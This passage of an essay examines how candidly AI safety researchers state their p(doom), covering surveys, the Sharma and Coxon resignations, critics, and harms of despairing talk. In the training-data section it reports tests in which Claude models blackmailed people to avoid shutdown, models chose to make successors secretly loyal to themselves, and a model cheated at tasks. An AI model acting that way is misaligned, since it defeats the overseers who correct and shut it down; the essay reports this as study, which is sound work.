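The survey data do not show that embarrassment is holding down public estimates on a large scale. Another commenter pointed out that if it were, anonymous surveys should produce higher estimates. Bensinger's did, with a median of 30% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. But three earlier anonymous surveys had produced notably lower figures. In the most recent of these, 75 respondents gave a median of 10%, even though the question also covered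 deliberate misuse and should therefore have drawn higher answers.

The two surveys differed in other ways that could explain the gap. Of the respondents who named an employer, 5 of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, against 1 of 43 in the other, but this can't be the whole explanation because Bensinger's median was still 26% without the MIRI staff and the people who named no employer. Bensinger also asked for a number, while the other survey offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have suggested that low answers were normal. These differences make it impossible to isolate the effect of embarrassment.

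However, AE Studio's respondents in 2024 overestimated how gloomy their colleagues were, which is the opposite of what one would expect if everybody was hiding their gloom. A hopeful person in a pessimistic group also has reason to keep quiet, since she may look naive or seem not to have understood the arguments. The argument from shading therefore requires candour from optimists too, and in some groups they may shade their views more than pessimists do.

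### What outsiders make of silence

A LessWrong commenter who had watched people from the field talk to the public warned that holding back also alarms outside audiences. The commenter wrote that audiences notice when a speaker avoids a question, and that most of them "freak out immediately" and assume a sinister reason. They then substitute their own fears for the missing answer. The commenter did not think the real reasons were sinister, but expected the problem to grow, because a movement loses control over which questions people ask it as it becomes prominent.

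The commenter's question was what a superintelligent system (one far more capable than any human) should aim at if somebody did manage to align it. Yudkowsky's old answer was "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. Campaigners prefer to talk about a moratorium, which is easier to explain and gives everyone a common enemy. The commenter suspected that this had led them to exaggerate how much a moratorium matters compared with whose goals a superintelligence would serve.

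Someone replied to the commenter that if alignment can't be solved in the time left, the question of goals is irrelevant for now, so leaving it out conceals nothing. The commenter accepted that some campaigners might sincerely hold this view, but noted that it was convenient for them. The commenter also thought alignment was more tractable than pessimists think, and said that people in government were starting to wonder whether campaigners were exaggerating their p(doom), and why.

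This evidence is one person's impressions of audiences, and it supports a different kind of candour from the one pessimists usually mean. Listeners in these conversations already knew that the speakers were worried, but became suspicious because of what the speakers left out. On the commenter's account, a higher p(doom) would only have made them more suspicious. The commenter also doubted that anyone can follow the rule "just tell the truth", because a speaker always has to choose which truths to tell and when. That is true, but a speaker who can't cover everything in a talk can still answer questions afterwards.

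### A letter about a world in peril

In 2026 the audience for these statements became much larger. In February Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic, where he had led the Safeguards Research Team since it was formed the year before and had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. According to The Telegraph India's *Anthropic AI safety researcher Mrinank Sharma resigns*, he wrote in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and a whole series of connected crises. He thought humanity's wisdom had to grow as fast as its power to affect the world. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and in the company, where people constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He hoped to take a degree in poetry and practise "courageous speech", and planned to move back to Britain and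 become invisible for a while.

The post drew more than a million views, according to The American Bazaar, and some of the press mocked it. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* counted four footnotes and a closing poem. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* took it more seriously but also found it hard to interpret.

Sharma was sincere, and he was under no obligation to explain himself to strangers. But his letter was of little use as a warning, because he gave no probability and named no decision that he thought Anthropic had got wrong. The American Bazaar thought he was hinting that the company's conduct did not match its public statements on safety. He may have meant that, or only that people everywhere find it hard to live up to their ideals, which the letter also says. Readers had to guess, much as the LessWrong commenter says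 audiences do when a speaker avoids a question.

### Coxon and Hubinger

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and posted a thread on X, which Revkin (2026) reproduces in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself. He said many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he said, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first.

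In his best-known sentence, Coxon wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. The survey commenter noticed shading their own views in the same way, though on a smaller scale and with far less at stake.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, said in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher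 resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Marks also wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems and can only nudge them towards better behaviour.

These statements are less hopeless than they sounded on television. "Could kill us all" is compatible with almost any probability, and Hubinger's figure is consistent with thinking that humanity will most likely survive the ten years it covers. That period also runs well beyond Coxon's "end of the decade", so Hubinger's endorsement doesn't cover the nearer date. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction and that he feared systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them. In the thread he called himself optimistic about the potential for coordination, but he did not think the world was on track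 to prevent a global race and said that preventing one might require a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities.

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake, and said that private companies should not be taking this decision alone. That position is much easier to discuss with the people who do the work than Yudkowsky's remark about "mostly fake" research.

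The posts reached about 100 million people, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). On the BBC's *Newsnight*, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". A syndicated article on NDTV noted that more researchers said publicly that AI might kill everyone. Politicians hurried to propose laws. Some people attacked Coxon instead of his argument, with false claims about how long he had worked at Anthropic and an unsupported story that he was a Democratic operative.

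It is hard to know how much of this was due to candour. In July, AI agents from OpenAI had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking for ways to slow automated AI development. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training before Coxon said anything. Hubinger's number was also not new. Nolan recalls a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked about losing control of advanced AI. A resignation and a reply from a named official at the same company reached the evening news, which the survey answers had not, at a moment when the public had just seen AI systems do something alarming.

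### What the critics said

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) thinks Coxon was in a good position to report what people at the two companies believe and was right to accuse them of hubris. But knowing how to train a model does not make someone an expert on wars or on how societies survive disasters. Marcus says he has never seen anyone from the pessimists' camp explain with any sophistication how a superintelligent machine with hostile aims would kill every last human. He thinks the best attempt is Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but he finds its explanation weak.

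Nathan Hamiel (2026) makes a similar demand, more rudely, in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*. He says that anyone who predicts extinction should be asked how it would happen. He thinks the usual answer, that a powerful enough AI will figure it out, is magic, not technology. He also complains that Coxon's confidence depends on superintelligence, which does not exist, and on a rapid burst of self-improvement, for which there is no evidence today. The second point needs some qualification because, according to NDTV, AI companies already report that models are helping to build better successors, though a burst too fast for people to supervise would go well beyond that.

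Pessimists have a reasonable answer to "how?". A beginner can be sure that a chess champion will beat him without knowing any of her moves in advance. But he has good reason to be sure, because he knows that she is much better at chess and is trying to win. Someone who forecasts extinction has to argue for the two corresponding claims about AI, and for a third, that superior intelligence would be enough to overcome the physical obstacles to killing eight billion people in very different places. Marcus is mainly asking about the third claim. Neither Coxon nor Hubinger argued for it in their posts, so their readers learned what two well-placed people believed but very little about whether to agree.

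Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, doubts that such estimates count as forecasts. In *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), he calls them "prophecies" because each depends on critical assumptions about how events will unfold that nobody can test. He and his colleagues studied how AI might cause extinction through nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They found that somebody would have to overcome significant constraints in each case, but they could not rule extinction out. Hamiel says that nobody ever rules out destruction, and that pessimists inflate a minuscule probability into a likely event. RAND's finding supports neither "minuscule" nor 10%, because the team had no way to put a number on the risk. That is a good reason to treat Hubinger's figure as a considered personal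 judgment and to ask him what he bases it on.

Several critics think such warnings do harm even when sincere. Marcus believes a decade of talk about doom has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors hear that the technology is strong enough to end the world and want a share. Hamiel calls this the "human extinction humble brag". The tech critic Paris Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, doubts that the industry can be trusted to describe where its technology is heading.

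This is a poor explanation of why Coxon and Hubinger spoke. Coxon gave up his job and asked for limits on his former employers. Hubinger announced that his company had no plan for its central safety problem while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which would be an unlikely way to promote them. But Marcus's claim is about the effects of such warnings, which can be bad even when the motives are good. It would be true if the warnings led investors to put in more money than they otherwise would have. Marcus offers no evidence to distinguish this from the more obvious reason for investing, which is that the models keep getting better and customers pay for them. The charge is plausible for the early years, when a frightening story may have done more to persuade investors than the products could, but it is harder to believe of companies that hope for valuations above a trillion dollars.

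Other critics worry about who and what gets attention. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quotes Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who thinks that rules designed around a "future fantasy" would distract governments from the systems they already have to deal with. In the same article, the linguist Emily Bender complains that reporters treat only industry insiders as experts and label everyone else "sceptics". Her complaint applies to Coxon's statement, which was prominent in large part because of where he had worked, although his years on pretraining gave him no special knowledge of extinction. The public deferred to him much as a newcomer to alignment defers to a famous researcher.

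### Estimates, feelings and advice

The critics' best objections are to estimates given without reasons, and the arguments for candour don't support such estimates either. The imaginary donor needed to know that the head of the research group put its chance at one in a hundred. She also needed to know why, because he might be wrong, or might be assuming that no other group would make progress. If he gives her only the number, he is asking her to defer to him, and she can't tell when he ought to revise it.

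His feelings would have told her much less. They are some evidence that he means what he says, and a person who describes the end of the world in a bored voice does invite doubt. But there are better ways to show sincerity. Coxon resigned, and Hubinger put his name to an embarrassing admission about his employer. Staying calm doesn't distort an estimate the way shading it does, since a colleague who calmly says "90%" has still given the same estimate. The outside audiences who distrusted evasive speakers wanted an answer, not more distress. Somebody who feels despair may have good reasons to tell a friend, but those reasons concern the friendship and his own health and are separate from the arguments here.

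These arguments are weaker still as a case for telling other people to stop working, because a low chance of survival doesn't by itself mean they should. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, claims that nobody in the field gives such advice. Coxon came closest in September, when he asked researchers at the AI companies whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". But the alternative he offered was to call for different conditions. Although he and Hubinger publicly agreed about the danger and the lack of a plan, Coxon left the industry and Hubinger stayed to work on the problem.

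## How despairing conversations can do harm

An honest, well-reasoned estimate can still leave the people who hear it worse off. Critics of hopeless talk have proposed six ways this happens. Loss of motivation has the best support, because people report experiencing it themselves. Three others have less support: people count one opinion many times, veterans discourage newcomers, and small working groups come under strain. The evidence is weaker still that hopeless talk leads to violence, and weakest that it does harm by entering the training data of AI systems.

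### Lost motivation

People usually try less hard when they think they are less likely to succeed. A researcher who hears that her project can't work may start later in the day, skip the tedious checks, or stop applying for grants. At least one reader of the 2022 post responded by going drinking, though others resolved to work harder.

Some people go further and claim that hopelessness brings about the failure it predicts. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that belief in inevitable doom is "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", a line that Simon Lermen, a critic of AI companies, quotes in *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*. One discouraged person can hardly change humanity's odds, but discouragement can more easily end a joint project. Suppose a project needs all four of its members to stay for a year, and each is 90% likely to do so. If they decide independently, the project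 has a 66% chance of surviving. If gloomy conversations reduce each person's likelihood of staying to 70%, the project's chance falls to 24%, and if it then collapses, the pessimists will seem to have been right.

Some of this lost motivation is a correct response to bad news. If a researcher learns that the chance of survival is 2%, not 50%, she can expect the same gain in the log odds of survival to save far fewer lives. She therefore has less reason to give up her evenings for the work, although it may still be the best use of them. And if her plan is worthless, it is good for her to lose enthusiasm for it. Losing motivation is harmful when the estimate is wrong, or when she loses interest in every plan because somebody has refuted one.

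Public campaigning may be an example. In a 2022 LessWrong discussion, one commenter complained that nearly all the field's money and labour had gone into research, and that they had spoken to perhaps a dozen people without finding a full-time activist. The commenter had needed less than an hour to convince their 60-year-old father, who was religious and non-technical, that AI was a serious danger. Someone replied that no competent person had tried to make a short case that people could pass on, because competent people could see they didn't know how. If enough people reason this way, nobody tests whether they are right.

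Others in the discussion pointed out that this history was wrong. MIRI had spent years on advocacy under its earlier name, the Singularity Institute, and Yudkowsky had taken two years away from research to write a long series of essays for the public. So the field had tried to persuade outsiders, but mostly those willing to read 1,700 pages. The huge audience for Jacob Coxon's resignation thread suggests that low expectations of the public had been at least partly mistaken, though by then AI systems had given people much more reason to listen.

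### Repetition mistaken for evidence

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a newcomer puts her p(doom) at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. During her first month five colleagues tell her that things look very bad. She treats each conversation as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, meaning that she thinks a colleague is twice as likely to say this if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Each conversation then doubles her odds:

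posterior odds = (1/4) × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8

Odds of 8 to 1 are a probability of 89%. But all five colleagues were repeating the same essay, and none of them had checked it, so she has only one piece of evidence. She should double her odds once, to 1 to 2, or 33%. Her mistake added 56 percentage points, even though nobody lied to her or exaggerated.

If one of the five had worked through the problem without relying on the essay, she could count two pieces of evidence and put her estimate at 50%. She needs to know how her colleagues reached their views, but people seldom mention this when talking about how bad things are. She may also pass the error on. If she tells the next newcomer that her estimate is 89%, he has a sixth opinion to count, and hers sounds more certain than the essay did.

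The AE Studio survey gives this worry some support. Its respondents overestimated their peers' pessimism, and some complained about the influence of a few thought leaders, as one would expect if a few gloomy arguments were circulating widely. But the survey did not ask people how they arrived at their estimates, so it can't show how often people double-count.

The same thing can happen with optimism. Five employees of an AI company who have all read the same reassuring internal memo are one source, however sincerely they agree. The public can make this mistake too. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks each had something of their own to report, but they had all worked at the same company, so a viewer would have been wrong to count them as three independent experts.

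### What veterans pass on to newcomers

Andrew Critch, who had already warned Yudkowsky that pessimism about coordination could be self-fulfilling, made a broader complaint in 2022. He based it on conversations with about 100 people aged over 30 who had worried about AI before it was fashionable, and on watching how they affected younger people at community events. Like him, they had all tried to warn mainstream thinkers and institutions, who ignored them or even scoffed. At least 30 of them had firmly concluded that such institutions knew nothing and could not be trusted.

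Critch called this something like intergenerational trauma. He thought it kept older members from forming close, trusting relationships with newcomers, and encouraged small groups to turn against the rest of the world and each other. He compared the older members' reasoning to the "fundamental attribution error", the habit of attributing people's behaviour to their character when their circumstances explain it better. Officials had ignored the warnings at a time when AI could do very little. A veteran who concludes that officials will never listen mistakes their response to those circumstances for a permanent human trait, and students who believe him may never try to warn officials themselves.

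John Wentworth replied that this was not specific to AI. Young people everywhere try to transform institutions, he said, and older people who have tried it are less hopeful because they know more. The veterans had also seen how governments handled COVID. He denied that anyone tells newcomers to give up. In his account, a newcomer proposes an idea, an older researcher points out a fundamental obstacle, and the newcomer offers patches that don't get past it. The older researcher then advises him to stop proposing solutions for a while and study the problem, which the newcomer hears as "there is nothing you can do".

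Critch answered that AI differs from most causes because the facts are changing so quickly. He thought the facts about animal welfare would look much the same in ten years, but the facts about AI would change, and public discussion with them. He said those 30 or so people had too little faith that the discussion could change, though he was not promising that everything would be fine. Wentworth partly accepted this, but added that climate change would have fitted Critch's description ten years earlier, and that changing how institutions behave is much harder than changing what people talk about.

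Events support Critch on the narrower question, since politicians who would once have ignored a warning about extinction hurried to propose laws after Coxon's thread. Wentworth's question, whether institutions will do anything sensible, is still open. One commenter in the 2022 discussion suggested a good way to test this, by giving decision-makers a sound argument on a point that is not yet widely accepted and seeing whether they answer it or dismiss it.

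Wentworth's claim that the veterans simply know more is weaker than it looks. If the same institutions ignored thirty people in the same years, those people's experiences are not thirty independent observations of how humanity responds to danger. The veterans also draw different lessons from their experience. One participant thought COVID had shown that it was easier than expected to get governments to listen and do marginally more sensible things.

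Wentworth is probably right that newcomers often mishear criticism of plans, but this doesn't remove the harm. Suppose a student suggests using a second AI to check the first. An older researcher explains that the checker will have the same blind spots, then explains why her next two ideas fail for the same reason. He has criticised three plans, but she goes home thinking there are no good ones. If she gives up, the result is much the same as if he had advised her to.

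Critch's evidence is one well-connected person's impressions. He did not say how many newcomers had lost heart, or compare them with newcomers who had met more cheerful veterans. Another commenter thought "trauma" was far too strong a word to describe older colleagues encouraging cynicism, since intergenerational trauma usually refers to damage that traumatised parents pass on to their children, often through abuse. Disillusioned people also don't necessarily give up. One veteran, who guessed there was a 15% chance that Critch had them in mind, had lost hope in the Singularity Institute by 2013. They then began studying why organisations fail at their stated aims, and were still trying to design better forms of government nine years later.

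### Strain inside a small organisation

Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. In October 2021 she published an account of her time around MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a closely connected organisation that ran workshops on reasoning. She wrote it after a former member of Leverage Research, another small and ambitious group, described being harmed there. Taylor thought much of what was bad about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR.

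In her account, people believed that AI might soon destroy the world and that very few of them could prevent it. Secrecy was so strict that researchers were not supposed to ask each other what they were working on. When she doubted that AI would arrive soon, someone told her that she must think her judgment was better than Yudkowsky's. She had a psychotic episode in late 2017 and spent time in hospital. She thought the atmosphere around the two organisations had contributed to the episode.

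A grim forecast is only one part of this atmosphere. Someone who thinks the world may end soon can still rest if she feels no special responsibility for preventing it, but she may feel guilty about every hour off if she thinks the outcome depends on her and a few colleagues. If she also can't discuss her work outside a small circle, she loses the friends who might have told her that she was exhausted or that the forecast was doubtful. And if people treat disagreement with a leader as arrogance, she may stop trusting her own doubts.

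Others disputed the causes. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, argued in the comments that Taylor had left out an important influence, a social circle outside the two organisations, and he put more of the blame there. He thought people in the circle encouraged each other to break down their ordinary ways of thinking, sometimes with psychedelic drugs. Taylor disagreed with this version. Alexander later added that the man he considered central to the circle also disagreed, and that they were still trying to work out what had happened. Other commenters objected that the comparison with Leverage made MIRI and CFAR look worse than Taylor's own evidence justified.

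Taylor's account is good evidence that she suffered and that the people around her held very grim expectations, but much weaker evidence that the expectations caused the suffering. Psychotic illness often begins in early adulthood, so a community of people mostly in their twenties will have some cases whatever its members believe. Secrecy, overwork, drugs and conflict among friends could each have contributed, and no single case can separate their effects. Even so, an organisation whose staff expect catastrophe has good reason to be careful about adding secrecy and a sense of unique responsibility.

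### Desperation and enemies

*Death and Desperation*, a short forum post prompted by Yudkowsky's 2022 post, raises the worry that people who feel cornered will turn to violence. The community teaches its members that they can make a difference if they are willing to work, which leads most of them to research or something equally harmless. But a lonely and depressed person who thinks his family is about to die, and who dreams of saving humanity, might take it as a reason to bomb a data centre. He could do this even if he thought the attack was unlikely to succeed, as long as he believed nothing else could work.

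His reasoning would be wrong even on very pessimistic assumptions. Suppose that humanity's chance of survival is 2%, and that an attack has a one in ten chance of raising it to 3%. Otherwise the attack discredits everyone who warns about AI, and the chance falls to 1%. On average, the attack would lower the chance of survival to 1.2%, a loss of two fifths. He would have nothing to lose only if the chance were already zero, in which case the attack could not help. Yudkowsky argued at length against unethical acts in the same post that prompted the worry, but a desperate reader may remember only the claim that everyone is going to die.

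The post had a score of −3 after five votes when one reader upvoted it for raising an important point. It gives no example of a person whom despair led to attack. An attacker's reading history wouldn't prove that despair was the cause either, because a hopeful person who is confident that sabotage will stop AI also has a motive. Someone who really feels that nothing can help has no reason to attack anything. The dangerous state of mind, which is narrower than despair, is the belief that every legitimate method has failed and one illegitimate method might still work.

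Hostility between groups is a milder and more common problem. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, a LessWrong post from 2026, describes how describing groups as enemies can make them enemies. If Alice tells the leaders of two rival groups that they obviously want to destroy each other, and they believe her, they will be less inclined to look for an agreement. The post's public example is a message in which Yudkowsky told the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, that the leaders of AI companies would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could.

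Several readers objected. One pointed out that hostility is often one-sided, and that a group may be worse off if it doesn't notice it has an enemy. Another thought that people who tone down what they say to preserve good relations will mislead others about important facts. For example, diplomats and policy researchers make plans that assume the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic can cooperate. This reader thought the two men's relationship had gone well beyond ordinary competition, and if so, the people making those plans need to know.

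A third reader said that people who insist on building something likely to destroy humanity are enemies, and that no compromise with them is possible. The best reply distinguished a person's actions from his character. A researcher who is told that his project endangers everyone can leave it, but one who is told that he is evil may conclude that he has nothing to lose by behaving worse. People who might have talked him out of the project may also decide that he can't be persuaded. Another participant thought this kind of talk was already driving away AI researchers who might otherwise have changed their minds.

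Hopelessness contributes to hostility when people give up on persuasion. Someone certain that no one at an AI company will ever listen has little reason to be polite to the people there, and Critch's veterans had reached a similar conclusion about mainstream institutions. But many hostile campaigners are hopeful. They tell stories about villains because these attract attention, and they would probably keep telling them even if their p(doom) fell by half.

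### Gloomy text as training data

Language models learn from text that includes stories and forum posts in which AI systems deceive and kill people. Alex Turner, who had objected to dignity points in 2022, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) that this could make models more dangerous. A model trained on many descriptions of misbehaving AI may learn that AIs typically misbehave. When developers then train it to act as an AI assistant, it may draw on that expectation.

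Turner does not want people to stop talking. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, asked him to say so prominently. Turner at first thought this was too defensive. He thought the harm done by public discussion, if any, was an empirical question, and he considered much speculation about doom misleading and low-quality. But he added a warning that the place to intervene is AI training and that pessimists should keep sharing their opinions. He doubted that self-censorship could make a difference among trillions of other words and word fragments. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he says the whole effect is still "pretty hypothetical".

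*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a controlled experiment. The researchers trained four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), changing only what the training text contained about AI. One version learned from ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most text about AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters. The last two learned from ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one version and well for the other.

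The researchers then gave each model short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Only some of the scenarios resembled situations in the artificial documents, so that the researchers could see whether any effect carried over to the rest.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
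|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The results support Turner's general idea, but adding bad examples had only a small effect, of six percentage points on the situations the documents covered and none on the others. Removing text about AI made a bigger difference, but the filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion, so the loss of gloomy text may not explain all of the improvement. Adding good examples made by far the biggest difference. Many of those documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so text can discuss the danger and still improve the model.

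Commercial models go through further training that teaches them to be helpful and safe. Tice and colleagues applied a simple version of this training to their models and instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model with good examples still did better, choosing badly 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model with extra bad examples also did slightly better than the ordinary one, possibly because later training can more easily correct behaviour that a model has already learned to represent. But the researchers found lasting harm when they added the bad examples late in the original training. The models were much smaller than commercial ones, each version was trained only once, and choosing between two written answers is much simpler than acting in the world.

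The experiment's main limitation for this dispute is that it did not test despair. A remark such as "I can't see the point of coming in to work" does not describe AI behaviour. An essay on how a model might deceive its operators is much closer to the documents in the experiment, whether or not the writer is confident that developers can prevent the deception. A more cheerful tone would therefore not remove any harm such an essay does.

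Anthropic brought the idea to a much larger audience in May 2026. Its earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed people in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that safety training had not covered such situations, and that the models had fallen back on expectations about AI learned earlier, most likely from science fiction. When they trained a model on documents about Claude's intended character and on stories about admirable AI systems, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

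Fortune (2026) reports that the company, in a post on X, blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Elon Musk asked, "So it was Yud's fault?", meaning Yudkowsky, then added, "Maybe me too". On the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Self-fulfilling misalignment?* (2026) drew the lesson that a positive world view and avoiding "negative emotional contagion" had never been more valuable to society. That lesson goes well beyond the evidence, since neither set of experiments measured human emotions or how they spread.

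Lermen replied that a remedy can work without showing what caused the problem. The model could have learned blackmail from stories about resentful human employees, or learned to seek power in later training, and many good examples might have overcome either. One commenter answered that if stories about AI can improve a model's behaviour, and the improvement survives further training, then earlier stories about AI are at least a plausible source of the problem. That seems right, but it doesn't show that gloomy text about AI was the actual cause. Lermen also objected that the theory "pressures people to shut up" and moves responsibility from the company that chooses the training data to the company's critics.

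AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that later training matters much more than the original training text. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model trained on false reports that Claude cheats at its tasks did cheat more, until ordinary further training removed most of the effect. The results from Tice and colleagues count partly against this, because the benefit of good examples survived later training. But they fit the group's other argument, that anything one person writes is "a drop in the ocean". Tice and colleagues used about five billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of artificial documents in their main training stage. A forum thread of 100,000 words contains roughly 130,000 tokens, so it would take nearly 40,000 such threads to match that amount, and commercial models learn from far more text than the models in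 the experiment did.

Developers can also filter or label their data without anyone else's permission, which is more practical than asking millions of people to avoid a subject. Martin Randall pointed out in the comments on Turner's post that if ordinary human text can produce dangerous models, developers need to know, and somebody has to discuss misaligned AI to tell them. Silence would have been the better policy only if human writing had otherwise been safe to train on and nobody had ever written about a murderous computer, and Randall noted that *2001: A Space Odyssey* had already ruled that out.

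## What surveys and experiments show

Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, ran the most direct survey of distress among people who do this kind of work. On the EA Forum, Clearer Thinking invited current and former workers to answer anonymous questions about the psychological challenges of working on high-impact problems and about what helped. The invitation mentioned existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare, climate change and global health, so the results describe a broader group than the AI safety community.

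Greenberg presented his findings in a 2026 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, whose written summary gives the sample as about 80 people. Greenberg puts it at 60 to 110, depending on the question, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out partway. Respondents were typically aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. The median respondent ticked six difficulties on a list.

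| Difficulty | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Trouble switching off after work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Some experience of burnout | 59% |
| Feelings of guilt | 56% |
| Worry or anxiety about the work | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Greenberg adds that 52% thought these difficulties hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

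These rates are high but uncertain. Even in a random sample of 80 people, the 29% for hopelessness or depression could easily be off by ten percentage points. This sample was not random, and people who struggle with their work have more reason to open a survey about struggling than people who don't. A list also draws out complaints that people might not have raised themselves. While 22% ticked fear of death, only about 9% mentioned it when describing their difficulties in their own words.

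In the most relevant item, Greenberg combined hopelessness with depression because depressed people so often feel hopeless. His 29% may therefore include people who despair about AI, people who despair about factory farming and people whose depression has nothing to do with either. If everyone who despaired about AI ticked the box, at most 29% of his respondents despaired about it. But he gave no separate figure for people who work on AI, and theirs could be higher.

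The more common complaints suggest that the people making them think their work matters a great deal. Someone who believed nothing she did could help would have little reason to feel guilty about taking a weekend off. One respondent wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough", since there is always more need than anyone can meet.

Some respondents said their anxiety fell once they started doing something about the problem, and a couple complained that the question about mental health had no option for people whom the work had helped. Rodriguez also spoke to therapists who treat people in these fields, and they had seen some clients become more hopeless after finding the problem harder than they had thought. The work can affect people either way, but therapists mostly see those who feel worse.

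The earlier surveys can't show whether distress rose after Yudkowsky's 2022 post. A 2018 survey measured how common mental health problems were in the EA community. *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* reports on a later questionnaire whose organisers chose not to measure this again, but to learn more about the members who had such problems.

### Scarce jobs and crowded timetables

A smaller survey covered people in Australia and New Zealand who worked in AI safety or wanted to. Its author, who helps build the field there and reports having no training in social science, began with 35 interviews of about an hour each. The author used these to list 15 career barriers and two common signs of poor mental health, then asked about all of them in a questionnaire. Of the 37 people who answered, 20 did not yet have a job in AI safety.

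The worst barriers were a lack of well-paid local jobs, rated 3.11 on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), and a lack of mentorship, rated 3.03. Of the 36 people who answered the question about loneliness, 14 felt lonely or disconnected often or always, and another 12 sometimes did. About 83% had negative emotions at least sometimes while pursuing their career. However, that question's examples were low confidence, self-doubt and fear of failure, which anyone competing for scarce jobs might feel, and it did not mention fear for humanity's future.

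People with secure and prestigious jobs are struggling too. On 22 September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several employees of the UK's AI Security Institute, which independently tests advanced models, had taken sick leave for stress and were having counselling. The newspaper's sources attributed the stress to the tight schedule for testing unreleased models and to alarm at how fast the technology was improving and spreading. The Korean broadcaster SBS summarises the report in *"AI 기업, 우리 목숨 걸고 도박"…안전 우려에 떠나는 연구원들*.

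An employee of Google DeepMind told the newspaper that making AI safer felt like an impossible mission, and that many people were leaving or taking time off for their mental health. This is the closest the report comes to the despair that critics of hopeless talk worry about. But the same employee also described feeling that they were building something harmful, and mentioned the dispute at Google in April over classified military work. A person could have these objections to an employer's conduct and still be confident that alignment is solvable.

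The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления* reports another explanation from a former employee of the institute, who thought that believing you are working on the most important problem in the world can produce a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture. Optimists can hold that belief too, and a manager who expects to save the world may drive her staff harder than one who expects to fail.

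The Financial Times report shows that the strain affects experienced people at well-known institutions. It can't show how common this is, because it relies on people who were willing to talk to a journalist, and "several" employees on sick leave could be a small or large share of a team.

### The forecast or the job

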